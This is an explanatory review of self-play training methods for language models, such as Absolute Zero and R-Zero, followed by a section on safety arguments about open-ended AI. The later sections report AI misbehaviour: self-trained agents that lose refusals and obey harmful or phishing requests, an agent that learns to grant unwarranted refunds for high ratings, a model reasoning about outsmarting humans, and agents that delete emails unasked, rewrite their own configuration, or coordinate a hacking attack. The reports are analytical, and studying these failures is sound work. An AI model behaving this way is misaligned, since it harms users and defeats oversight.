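Training starts from a single program that returns whatever it receives. The untrained model writes a first batch of problems, which go into a store, and the system then repeats five steps:

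1. The model reads six problems from the store and writes a different one. For induction, it instead takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects any program that crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the interpreter's output becomes the correct answer, and the problem joins the store.
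3. The model attempts the problem eight times, which gives an estimate of its success rate.
4. As solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer costs 0.5, and an answer in the wrong format costs 1.
5. The algorithm updates the model on its work in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same type of problem.

Because the interpreter computes the answer, the model can write a problem it cannot solve and still have a correct answer to check against. The system also excludes the simplest problems with random answers. Running each program twice is a weak test for this, since a program that rolls a die would give the same number both times in one case out of six. The list of forbidden modules is more effective, because it includes those that supply random numbers and the time.

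### Which problem pays the proposer best

If *s* is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 when *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a different formula, 1 − 2 × |*s* − ½|. The table applies both formulas to eight attempts.

| Attempts that succeed, of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|
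| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say they aim for problems of moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts.

The proposer can't control how the eight attempts turn out. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the proposer's average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>, where the second term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. If *p* is one in eight, all eight attempts fail about 34% of the time, so the average reward is only 0.53. The rule most favours problems with *p* of about 26%, where the average reward is 0.65. With 100 attempts per problem, the most rewarded success rate would drop to about 5%, so measuring difficulty more precisely would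 push the proposer toward harder problems.

Targets get harder for the same reason as in AMIGo. Once practice raises the solver's success rate on some kind of problem from 25% to 75%, the average reward for proposing it falls from 0.65 to 0.25, and the proposer gets more reward from something harder. Zhao and colleagues saw mild competition between the two roles during training, in which one role's reward tended to fall when the other's rose.

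### Gains by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Overall before | Overall after | Gain | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
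| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every practice problem was about code. Some of the improvement may come from ability that the models already had but seldom used. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion one (20.2 against 23.9), which is hard to explain if the benchmarks measured everything the larger model could do. Llama also occasionally produced alarming reasoning while inventing problems.

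The proposer's reward accounts for a small part of the gain. In one test on the plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, which already asks for problems that demand deep reasoning. The score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method, so about four fifths of the improvement did not need the reward. Removing the six example problems that the proposer reads before writing had a larger effect, and the score reached only 43.8. In this system, the variety of the problems seems to have mattered more than setting them at the right difficulty.

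Zhao and colleagues also tried to build in escalation directly by requiring some new programs to use one to three earlier ones. The model often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result. That met the requirement without making the problem harder, and they dropped the idea.

### Measuring whether the problems get harder

On two standard measures, the proposer's programs became more complex during training, although neither measure counted toward its reward. More complex code doesn't necessarily make a harder problem. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the proposer often made its programs look more convoluted than necessary. When the solver rebuilt the same functions from examples, its versions were slightly simpler on average.

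Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the problems got harder during training. The solver's success rate can't show this, because the solver is changing too. So they collected 800 deduction problems from different points in a training run and gave them all to two fixed models, the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model and the model it had started from. Each model attempted each problem eight times. The later problems were harder and drew longer responses. The trained model wrote short answers to easy problems and longer answers to hard ones, while the starting model adjusted its length much less.

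This is good evidence of target escalation, though it covers only one type of problem and one size of model. We would also expect escalation from this reward, since the solver was improving and the proposer earned most from problems a fixed distance beyond the solver's ability.

Chae and colleagues then replaced the proposer's reward with R-Zero's formula, which moves the target to a 50% success rate. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, though in theory the change should have helped, because what Foster and colleagues call learnability is highest at 50%. This drop and the small loss from leaving the proposer untrained suggest that the exact target doesn't matter much, at least for models of this size.

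### The base model as a ceiling

The problems can get harder without the model becoming able to solve any that it couldn't solve before. Chae and colleagues tested for this using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A on 40% of its attempts and problem B on 2%, and after training it solves A on 90% and B on none. With one attempt per problem, its average rises from 21% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model would almost always solve A at least once and would solve B 87% of the time, for an average of 93%, while the trained model would average 50%.

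The real results were a milder version of this. The self-trained models did better than their starting models at small *k* and worse at large *k*, but the difference at large *k* was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly makes good answers more frequent, and that it preserves the model's range better than ordinary training with verifiable rewards.

They also give a theoretical argument, which builds on earlier work about training on fixed questions. In simplified form, each update changes the probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* like this:

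new probability = old probability × *w*(*y*, *x*) ÷ *Z*(*x*),

where *w* is larger for answers that earned more reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an answer starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero however large *w* is. Harder problems do not help, because they change which questions the model practises on and not which answers it is able to give.

Language models give almost every piece of text some tiny probability, so the strict version of the argument rarely applies. Chae and colleagues therefore add a second version, in which one update can multiply the total probability of very rare answers by at most a constant. This limit is much weaker over a whole run because the growth compounds. If the constant allowed 10% growth per update, 200 updates could multiply the total by almost 200 million. The formula also treats each question separately, but in a real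 network, practice on one question changes the weights the model uses for every other. A correct answer could therefore become more likely even though the model has never produced it.

A more practical reason to expect a ceiling is that a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never produces. This also limits the proposer, which earns nothing for a problem that the solver gets wrong in all eight attempts, so the difficulty can rise only as far as the solver sometimes succeeds. There are practically unlimited possible Python programs, apart from rules such as a 10-second running time. The targets in Absolute Zero therefore stop rising when the learner stops improving, whereas the throwing robot's stopped at the limit of its motors. Chae and colleagues think that outside data, deliberate exploration, a larger model or better tools could raise the ceiling.

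### R-Zero: problems without an answer key

A Python interpreter can check only problems about programs. R-Zero, a system by Huang and colleagues, invents mathematics questions in ordinary language and has no outside source of correct answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turn. The solver answers each new question ten times. The most common answer becomes the question's label, and *s* is the share of answers that agree with it. The solver later earns a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the label.

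The challenger's reward therefore depends on whether the solver's answers agree with one another, not on whether they are correct. The table shows four invented cases, and the correct answer in the first three is 12.

| The solver's ten answers | Label | Agreement, *s* | Challenger's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 every time | 12 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 12 five times, and five different wrong answers | 12 | 0.5 | 1 |
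| 14 five times, 12 three times, and two others | 14 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten different answers to a question that makes no sense | Any of them | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The formula gives the second and third questions the same reward, although the third teaches the solver a mistake. R-Zero does filter out the fourth. The challenger writes 8,000 questions per round, and the solver trains only on those where three to seven of the ten answers agree. Without this filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

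The challenger also loses reward for repetition. An algorithm groups questions in the same batch that share a lot of wording, and each question's reward falls in proportion to the size of its group. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are nearly the same, the reward for each falls by 0.25.

After three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and from 48.6 to 53.7 for the 8-billion version. Averages for the same model differ by up to a point between parts of the paper. Two models from the OctoThinker family, which derives from Llama, gained only 2.7 and 2.1 points. The smaller Qwen model finished within a point of the score it reached when trained on human-labelled problems. Training the challenger mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, especially for the smaller model. With an untrained challenger, the 4-billion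 model made about a third of its gain and the 8-billion model about two thirds.

### Harder questions and worse labels

Huang and colleagues measured difficulty by taking 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and having GPT-4o supply the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each version of the model answered correctly and the percentage of R-Zero's own labels that were correct.

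| Questions from | Starting model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

The round 1 solver's score fell with each new set of questions, from 59% to 47%. Each set had only 200 questions, so any of these scores could be off by about 7 points, and the starting model scored higher on the second set than on the first. Still, the overall trend agrees with what Chae and colleagues found. The three solvers correctly answered 59.0%, 51.5% and 50.5% of the questions from their own rounds. The challenger thus kept the success rate close to its target while the questions got harder, as the 10–90 rule does with throwing distances.

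The labels got worse over the same three rounds. A majority vote tends to give the wrong label when the solver makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer. Taking more votes would not fix this, because the mistake would only become more likely to win. Both trends arise because the challenger is rewarded most for questions that split the solver's answers.

Training longer eventually made the models worse. The next table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score and label accuracy over four rounds, with accuracy judged this time by Google's Gemini. Gemini marked more strictly than GPT-4o, but accuracy fell by both measures. In the last two columns, one model played both roles.

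| Round | Score, two models | Labels correct | Score, one model | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

A single model did worse from the start, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero can use one model because the interpreter determines what is correct.

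Bad labels cannot fully explain the decline. Huang and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, when 70.6% of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when fewer than half of its labels were right. They think a second cause is *model collapse*, in which a model that trains only on its own output loses variety and exaggerates its biases. All the sizes they tested declined, though larger models declined later.

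### Bringing in outside material: SPICE and R-Few

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, describe the same two problems. The model drifts by reinforcing its own errors, and its questions lose diversity as they converge on what it already knows. They report that Absolute Zero also tends to level off quickly, so a reliable answer key alone does not prevent stalling. Their remedy, R-Few, adds a small amount of human material to R-Zero.

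R-Few uses 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Before writing a question, the challenger reads between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on a mixture of the challenger's questions and the human ones. It keeps only those it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time, and the human examples carry extra weight. Yu and colleagues also describe a term that rewards the challenger for staying close to the human questions, but their published formula for the reward omits it.

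*SPICE*, which Liu, Jin and colleagues described in 2025, gets its outside material from a large collection of documents. As Yu and colleagues explain it, the challenger writes a question about a document, and the correct answer comes from the text instead of from a vote. The reward for a valid question is

exp(−(*V* − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02),

where *V* is the variance of the sampled answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, *V* is *s*(1 − *s*). The reward is then 1 at a 50% success rate, still 0.92 at 30% or 70%, and 0.28 at 10% or 90%. SPICE therefore has a broad band of well-paid difficulty where R-Zero has a sharp peak.

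The table shows average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves and took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Training | Human examples | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
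| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 0, with a document collection | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

General-Reasoner trained on the full set of human examples. The larger R-Few model matched it with a twentieth of the data, but the smaller one did not. At both sizes, the two methods that used outside material did better than the two that used none. Yu and colleagues claim only that R-Few delays the plateau.

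### Questions that only look different

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares the wording of questions within one batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty fell steadily during training while actual repetition rose. The challenger was reusing ideas from earlier rounds, which the penalty had no record of. It was also writing questions that differed in wording but needed the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is solved the same way as one about cars and their wheels.

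Their system, R-Diverse, makes two changes. It first has a separate language model turn each question into a short program that solves it, with neutral names in place of chickens and cars. It then compares the programs, so the two puzzles count as nearly identical. It also keeps a memory of all the useful questions from earlier rounds and charges the challenger

½ × (similarity to the closest old question − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity to all old questions − 0.25),

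counting either bracket as zero if it is negative. If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor and 0.35 to the memory as a whole, the charge is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25. The most that a question can earn for its difficulty in this version is 0.5, so this one loses half its value. To keep the solver from forgetting, 30% of its training questions come from the memory.

R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds, while R-Zero got worse after three and drifted back toward the starting model's level. R-Diverse's final mathematics average was 52.6 against R-Zero's 49.1 with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 56.5 against 54.7 with the 8-billion-parameter one. After three rounds, R-Diverse led by 1.6 and 0.7 points, so about half of its final lead with the smaller model came from being able to train for longer.

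R-Diverse still takes its labels from the solver's majority vote, and five rounds are too few to show whether the method prevents the decline or only delays it.

Chae and colleagues also found that *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible continuations, fell throughout Absolute Zero's training. It fell more slowly when they trained only the solver. Training the proposer toward the problems that earn the most reward thus further reduces the variety of the model's output, which may be one reason why it adds so little to the final score.

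### Extensions in 2026

*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the method beyond code and mathematics to agents that answer questions by searching for information. The proposer writes questions that are hard but possible to check, and adjusts them to the solver's performance. The reported results match or exceed those of strong agents trained on curated questions. Search could also help with the base-model ceiling, because a document the agent finds can lead it to an answer it would never have produced alone.

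*MM-Zero* (2026) covers questions about images, for which earlier systems needed at least some real pictures to start from. It adds a coder between the proposer and the solver. The proposer describes a visual idea and writes a question, the coder writes a program that draws the picture, and the solver answers the question from the picture. The paper reports gains on a wide range of benchmarks. *LongZero* (2026) applies training without human data to reasoning over long texts, and lists earlier extensions to games and agents.

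Huang and colleagues thought R-Zero would be difficult to apply to creative writing or conversation, which have no single correct answer for a majority vote to find. *G-Zero* (2026) addresses this problem with self-play for open-ended generation. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, and its full title, *Unified Challenger–Solver–Judge Self-Evolution from Zero Data*, implies that all three develop together. Such a judge could replace the majority vote and mark answers that no program can check. But if the three roles start from the same model, they start with the same blind spots, and R-Zero's labels were worst when one model did everything. ChatGPT's judgements in LMA3 had the same weakness.

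Nearly all the detailed evidence on how these systems behave comes from small models. The experiments with Absolute Zero, R-Zero, R-Few and R-Diverse used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so they can't show how far leading laboratories use self-made problems to train their largest systems. Company researchers are working on the idea, since R-Zero and R-Few come from Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle. Chae and colleagues also describe AlphaProof, with which Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as self-play with a pretrained language model. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, much as Absolute Zero uses Python to check its problems.

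## 2020 to 2026: the safety argument about systems that choose their own goals

If a robot only ever throws a ball 5 metres, an engineer can check once that nobody is standing within range, but if it chooses its own distances, the engineer has to check again as it improves. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have made a broader argument about open-ended systems, which keep producing new things, whether or not they set their own goals. They argue that the ability to keep producing new things makes these systems both useful and hard to control, and that passing a safety test today is weak evidence of what a system will do later.

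### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast two ways of searching for a good system. In directed search, an engineer writes the desired result as a formula, and an algorithm improves a system until it scores well. In open-ended search, the engineer sets up conditions, such as a population of agents that must survive and reproduce, and sees what develops. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this engineer to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but doesn't design the products.

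They describe three levels that can come apart:

- The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The *explicit incentives* are the pressures that the experimenter actually programs.
- The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents have learned to pursue.

The designers of the throwing robot want it to throw well without hitting anyone, but they program the 10–90 rule, which includes neither aim. Directed search can also have a gap between what designers want and what they program, but its explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. In open-ended search, the incentive is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good.

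Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution. Evolution explicitly rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was a by-product. People also acquired desires that only roughly track reproduction, which is why they can enjoy sex and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that love, justice and intellectual life arose in large part from such departures, whereas much AI safety research treats an agent that departs from its training objective as a failure. An experimenter might therefore want agents to develop goals beyond the incentives that produced them, but nobody knows how to get the good departures without the bad ones.

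The evidence on whether people can steer such a process is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and made foxes tame within 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, the toads did great ecological damage and didn't solve it.

Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. One is to stop a search partway, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they drift apart. Another is to look for as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. They thought many near-term risks would probably come from unexpected failures when agents move from simulators into the real world, because open-ended search in the real world was then too expensive.

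### What counts as open-ended

The argument became more precise when Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave open-endedness a formal definition. In their account, a system produces a series of *artefacts*, which can be anything an observer can examine, such as mazes, proofs or successive versions of an agent. The observer predicts later artefacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error in predicting artefact *T* after seeing only the first *t* artefacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

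- *Novelty*: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, something even harder to predict is always still to come.
- *Learnability*: for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given later artefact easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned that every pixel is equally likely to take any value, no later picture is harder to predict than the current one. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. The definition of Sigaud and colleagues requires only that something new will always appear later, and is less precise about what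 counts as new.

How well the throwing robot can be predicted depends on the observer. Under the 10–90 rule, its reach grows by 2 metres a round until it levels off at 30 metres in the thirteenth round. The table gives the errors, in metres, of an observer who always predicts that the robot will throw as far as it did in the last round the observer saw.

| Last round seen | Error for round 10 | Round 12 | Round 13 | Round 14 |
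|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The errors grow from left to right, which shows novelty, and shrink from top to bottom, which shows learnability. They stop growing after round 13, so Hughes and colleagues would call this robot *finitely* open-ended, with a time horizon of 13 rounds. They put the horizon of AdA, DeepMind's agent for unfamiliar tasks, at about a month of training, after which the range of tasks and the size of its network limited it.

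A second observer who noticed the steady gain of 2 metres a round would predict rounds 2 to 12 perfectly and find nothing new in them. Target escalation is therefore different from open-endedness, since a target can rise on a completely predictable schedule. A system can also be open-ended without having goals, because the definition of open-endedness mentions neither goals nor difficulty.

### Would superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

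Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. Humanity keeps accumulating knowledge without an obvious end, so they conclude that a system which outdoes people must also keep accumulating it. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't qualify, because an observer who can model the data will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. In principle a dataset could exist that teaches open-ended discovery, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect it beforehand, because people seldom record how inventions and ideas came about. The system would have to try things and learn from the results, and they suggest agents that set their own goals as one way to do this.

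The inference depends on what the "wide range of tasks" includes. If it includes making new discoveries indefinitely, open-endedness follows almost by definition. But a system could beat every human at a long, fixed list of tasks without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues also expected that improvement from scaling up passive data would soon level off. That prediction has not been cleanly tested, because developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

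If Hughes and colleagues are right that superhuman AI requires open-endedness, developers cannot avoid the control problem by leaving open-endedness out. They accept this and treat safety as part of the minimum specification. An engineer can change an ordinary agent's behaviour by editing its objective, but open-ended systems often have no clear objective to edit. People also have to understand the artefacts a system produces well enough to oversee it. Hughes and colleagues note that a system that went beyond human understanding would stop being learnable for people, and so would no longer be open-ended for them. However, the system could keep running after it stopped meeting that definition.

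### Why a safety check can expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turned the definition into an argument about testing. They first posted it in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm that artefact *A* does, which is zero or more, and let *M*<sub>t</sub> be the observer's model after *t* artefacts. The observer's estimate of the risk from a later artefact is

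*R*<sub>t</sub>(*A*<sub>T</sub>) = E[*h*(*A*<sub>T</sub>) | *M*<sub>t</sub>].

An artefact passes if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. The certification fails over time if, for some *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*,

*R*<sub>t</sub>(*A*<sub>t′</sub>) ≤ ε and *R*<sub>t</sub>(*A*<sub>t\*</sub>) > ε.

Suppose a footpath crosses the field 20 metres from the throwing robot, and inspectors approve the robot after round 5, when its reach is 15 metres. Rounds 6 and 7, at 17 and 19 metres, are safe, but round 8, at 21 metres, is unsafe even though nobody has changed the software. If the path were 40 metres away, the robot's targets would rise in the same way but stop at 30 metres, so the inspectors' approval would remain valid.

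So a rising target makes an earlier safety check invalid only if pursuing the higher targets leads to something harmful. The table shows which steps of the argument follow from the definition and which need further support.

| Step | Does it follow from novelty and learnability? |
|---|---|
| For an observer who stops learning, harder-to-predict artefacts are always still to come | Yes, this is the novelty condition |
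| The observer gives those artefacts a lower probability | Only with an assumption that ties prediction error to probability |
| Some of them will be harmful | No, this needs a premise about where harm lies |
| Some of them will conflict with human values | No, as Sheth and colleagues acknowledge |

Sheth and colleagues state the assumption in the second row, and it holds for the usual ways of measuring error. A small gap remains because novelty depends on averages. Suppose the observer always gives artefact 6 a probability of 50%, and gives artefact 9 a probability of 99% in six cases out of ten and 1% in the other four. Artefact 9 then has the larger average error on the standard logarithmic scale (1.85 against 0.69), but also the higher average probability (about 60% against 50%).

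Sheth and colleagues write that failures of alignment over time do not follow from their two conditions alone, because deriving them also requires a notion of human values. The derivation also requires the claim that some of the new artefacts will violate those values. A program that composed surprising but learnable melodies for ever would meet both conditions and might never hurt anyone. The claim is much more plausible for their own example, a system that makes scientific discoveries and could come across dangerous biological agents.

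Their formula also uses the same model, *M*<sub>t</sub>, for both risk estimates, so it describes a danger that the inspectors already foresee. At round 5 they expect round 8 to be dangerous and could approve the robot for only two more rounds. The problem is worse if they wrongly expect the robot to stop improving at 15 metres.

Learnability helps somewhat here, since inspectors who come back more often make better predictions, but whether that is enough depends on the system. If the prediction error ℓ(*t*, *T*) is *T* − *t*, an inspector predicting one step ahead always has an error of 1. If it is 2*T* − *t*, the one-step error is *T* + 1, which grows without limit. Both systems satisfy novelty and learnability, so a system can meet the definition whether or not frequent checks would keep up.

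Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting behaviour. This contrast is weaker than it looks. The hide-and-seek agents surprised their designers by riding boxes, even though their reward never changed. The throwing robot's targets are easy to predict, although it picks them itself.

### Safety tests before and after self-training

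Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use *misevolution* to mean a self-improving agent's drift toward undesirable or harmful behaviour. In several experiments, they test a model, let it improve itself, and test it again.

The study began with five models that had trained on their own data. Four came from Absolute Zero and had 7 or 14 billion parameters. The fifth, from a method called AgentGen, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks in environments that a language model had written. The Absolute Zero models received requests for harmful help, including 400 from the test set HarmBench and about 21,000 from another, SALAD-Bench. The two that specialise in code also received 160 requests for malicious programs. The AgentGen model faced 2,000 test cases for agents. In most of these tests, another model judged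 whether each response was safe.

All five models were less safe after self-training. Shao and colleagues then repeated Absolute Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety fell gradually throughout, even when the problems the model wrote for itself contained nothing harmful.

The damage was hard to undo. After self-training, 59.5% of the 7-billion-parameter base model's responses were safe. A short round of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below the model's level before self-training.

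They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and writes its own curriculum. It sets itself tasks that focus on its recent failures, and the tasks get harder as it improves, which is a form of target escalation. On RiOSWorld, a safety test for computer-using agents, it formed unsafe intentions more often after training in most risk categories. The trained agent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided clicking on phishing websites.

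A likely reason is that the curriculum tracks only failed tasks. SAGG-RIAC sends a robot back to practise a skill when its success rate at that skill drops, but only if the skill is in its goal space. Refusing a request is not one of SEAgent's tasks, so the curriculum would not detect that the agent had stopped refusing. Shao and colleagues suggest two related causes. Safety training may be shallow and easily worn away, and repeated feedback on tasks may strengthen a preference for finishing them.

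Comparing a model before and after training cannot show that choosing its own problems made it less safe, because ordinary training on problems written by people might have had the same effect. Some of the change in the Absolute Zero models could also come from a gain in ability. Two of the four started as base models, which have had little training in answering requests, and a judge may rate a muddled answer to a harmful request as safe. A model that reasons better gives fewer muddled answers, so its safety rating could fall as its reasoning improves.

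### The same decline on tasks that people set

Other experiments by Shao and colleagues help separate these explanations, because in two of them people set the tasks. SE-Agent, which is unrelated to SEAgent, is a programming agent that writes down strategies from past attempts and reads them before new ones. AFlow rearranges the steps in a group of language-model calls. Neither changes the model's weights. SE-Agent spent three rounds on a standard set of software repairs, and AFlow spent 20 on a standard set of programming exercises. The table shows how they responded to the 160 requests for malicious programs.

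| System | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful request succeeded, before | Harmful request succeeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

AFlow's final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them into one. When the request was for malware, the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, such as one that actually contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

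These systems lost their refusals even though they chose none of their own goals. The results support the claim that a safety check can become outdated as a system keeps adapting, but they don't show that self-chosen goals make this worse. To test that, an experimenter would have to train one copy of a model on problems it sets itself and another on a fixed set for the same length of time, then compare the two.

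Another experiment shows how quickly a safety test can go out of date. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered past conversations and the ratings it got for them. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with 10 requests after every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The test at round 50 would have given no warning. Because each test had only 10 requests, the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Regular tests can more easily catch a slow decline like the one seen in Absolute Zero.

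### The "uh-oh moment"

While training Llama 3.1 with Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues found the model writing in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment". They report several instances of worrying reasoning from this model and conclude that such a system still needs oversight, even though it doesn't need problems written by humans.

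The passage is at most a reason to count similar cases and check whether they go along with any change in what the model does. Zhao and colleagues quote one example and give no rate, so it could be one response in a hundred or one in a million. Finding out whether training made such passages more common would require giving the same prompts to the original Llama model and counting. The wording also has an ordinary explanation, because "outsmart" is a fair description of the proposer's job. Its prompt asks for difficult problems, and it gets more reward for ones that the solver usually gets wrong.

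### Incidents in 2026

Sheth and colleagues add cases from 2026 involving OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In one, an agent began deleting a user's emails without asking, and the user could not stop it remotely. It had been told to ask first, but the program dropped that instruction while condensing the agent's memory. This memory failure occurred while the agent was pursuing its user's task and has little to do with novelty.

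In another reported case, which is closer to their argument, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in its behaviour for two weeks. The file was part of what was supposed to guide the agent, so the additions made any earlier inspection of it out of date. Both cases are anecdotes about single agents.

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Levine says that hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site, and that they got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Nobody had built these agents to be autotelic, and they had no goal generator or rule for moving on to harder targets. In asymmetric self-play, Alice supplies Bob's goals by design, but the July incident shows that agents can also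 pass goals to one another when no designer has planned for it. An inspector who looks only for a goal generator can therefore miss where a goal comes from.

Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination is no evidence of safety. They are answering an optimistic reply to the safety argument, that groups of agents may settle into cooperative behaviour without anyone imposing it. The incident, in which hundreds of agents worked together on a break-in, is a good example of their point.

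### Robustness, simulators and the cost of caution

Open-ended methods also make systems safer. A robot hand that has practised under many versions of gravity copes better with the real one, and a generator that looks for an agent's weak points can find failures before users do. The same approach can search for requests that make a language model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. Sheth and colleagues accept all this, and their proposals include using open-ended systems to test and oversee others, but they argue that the same methods can also lead a system into situations that nobody has tested. Both points can be true of one system, so robustness has to be weighed case by case.

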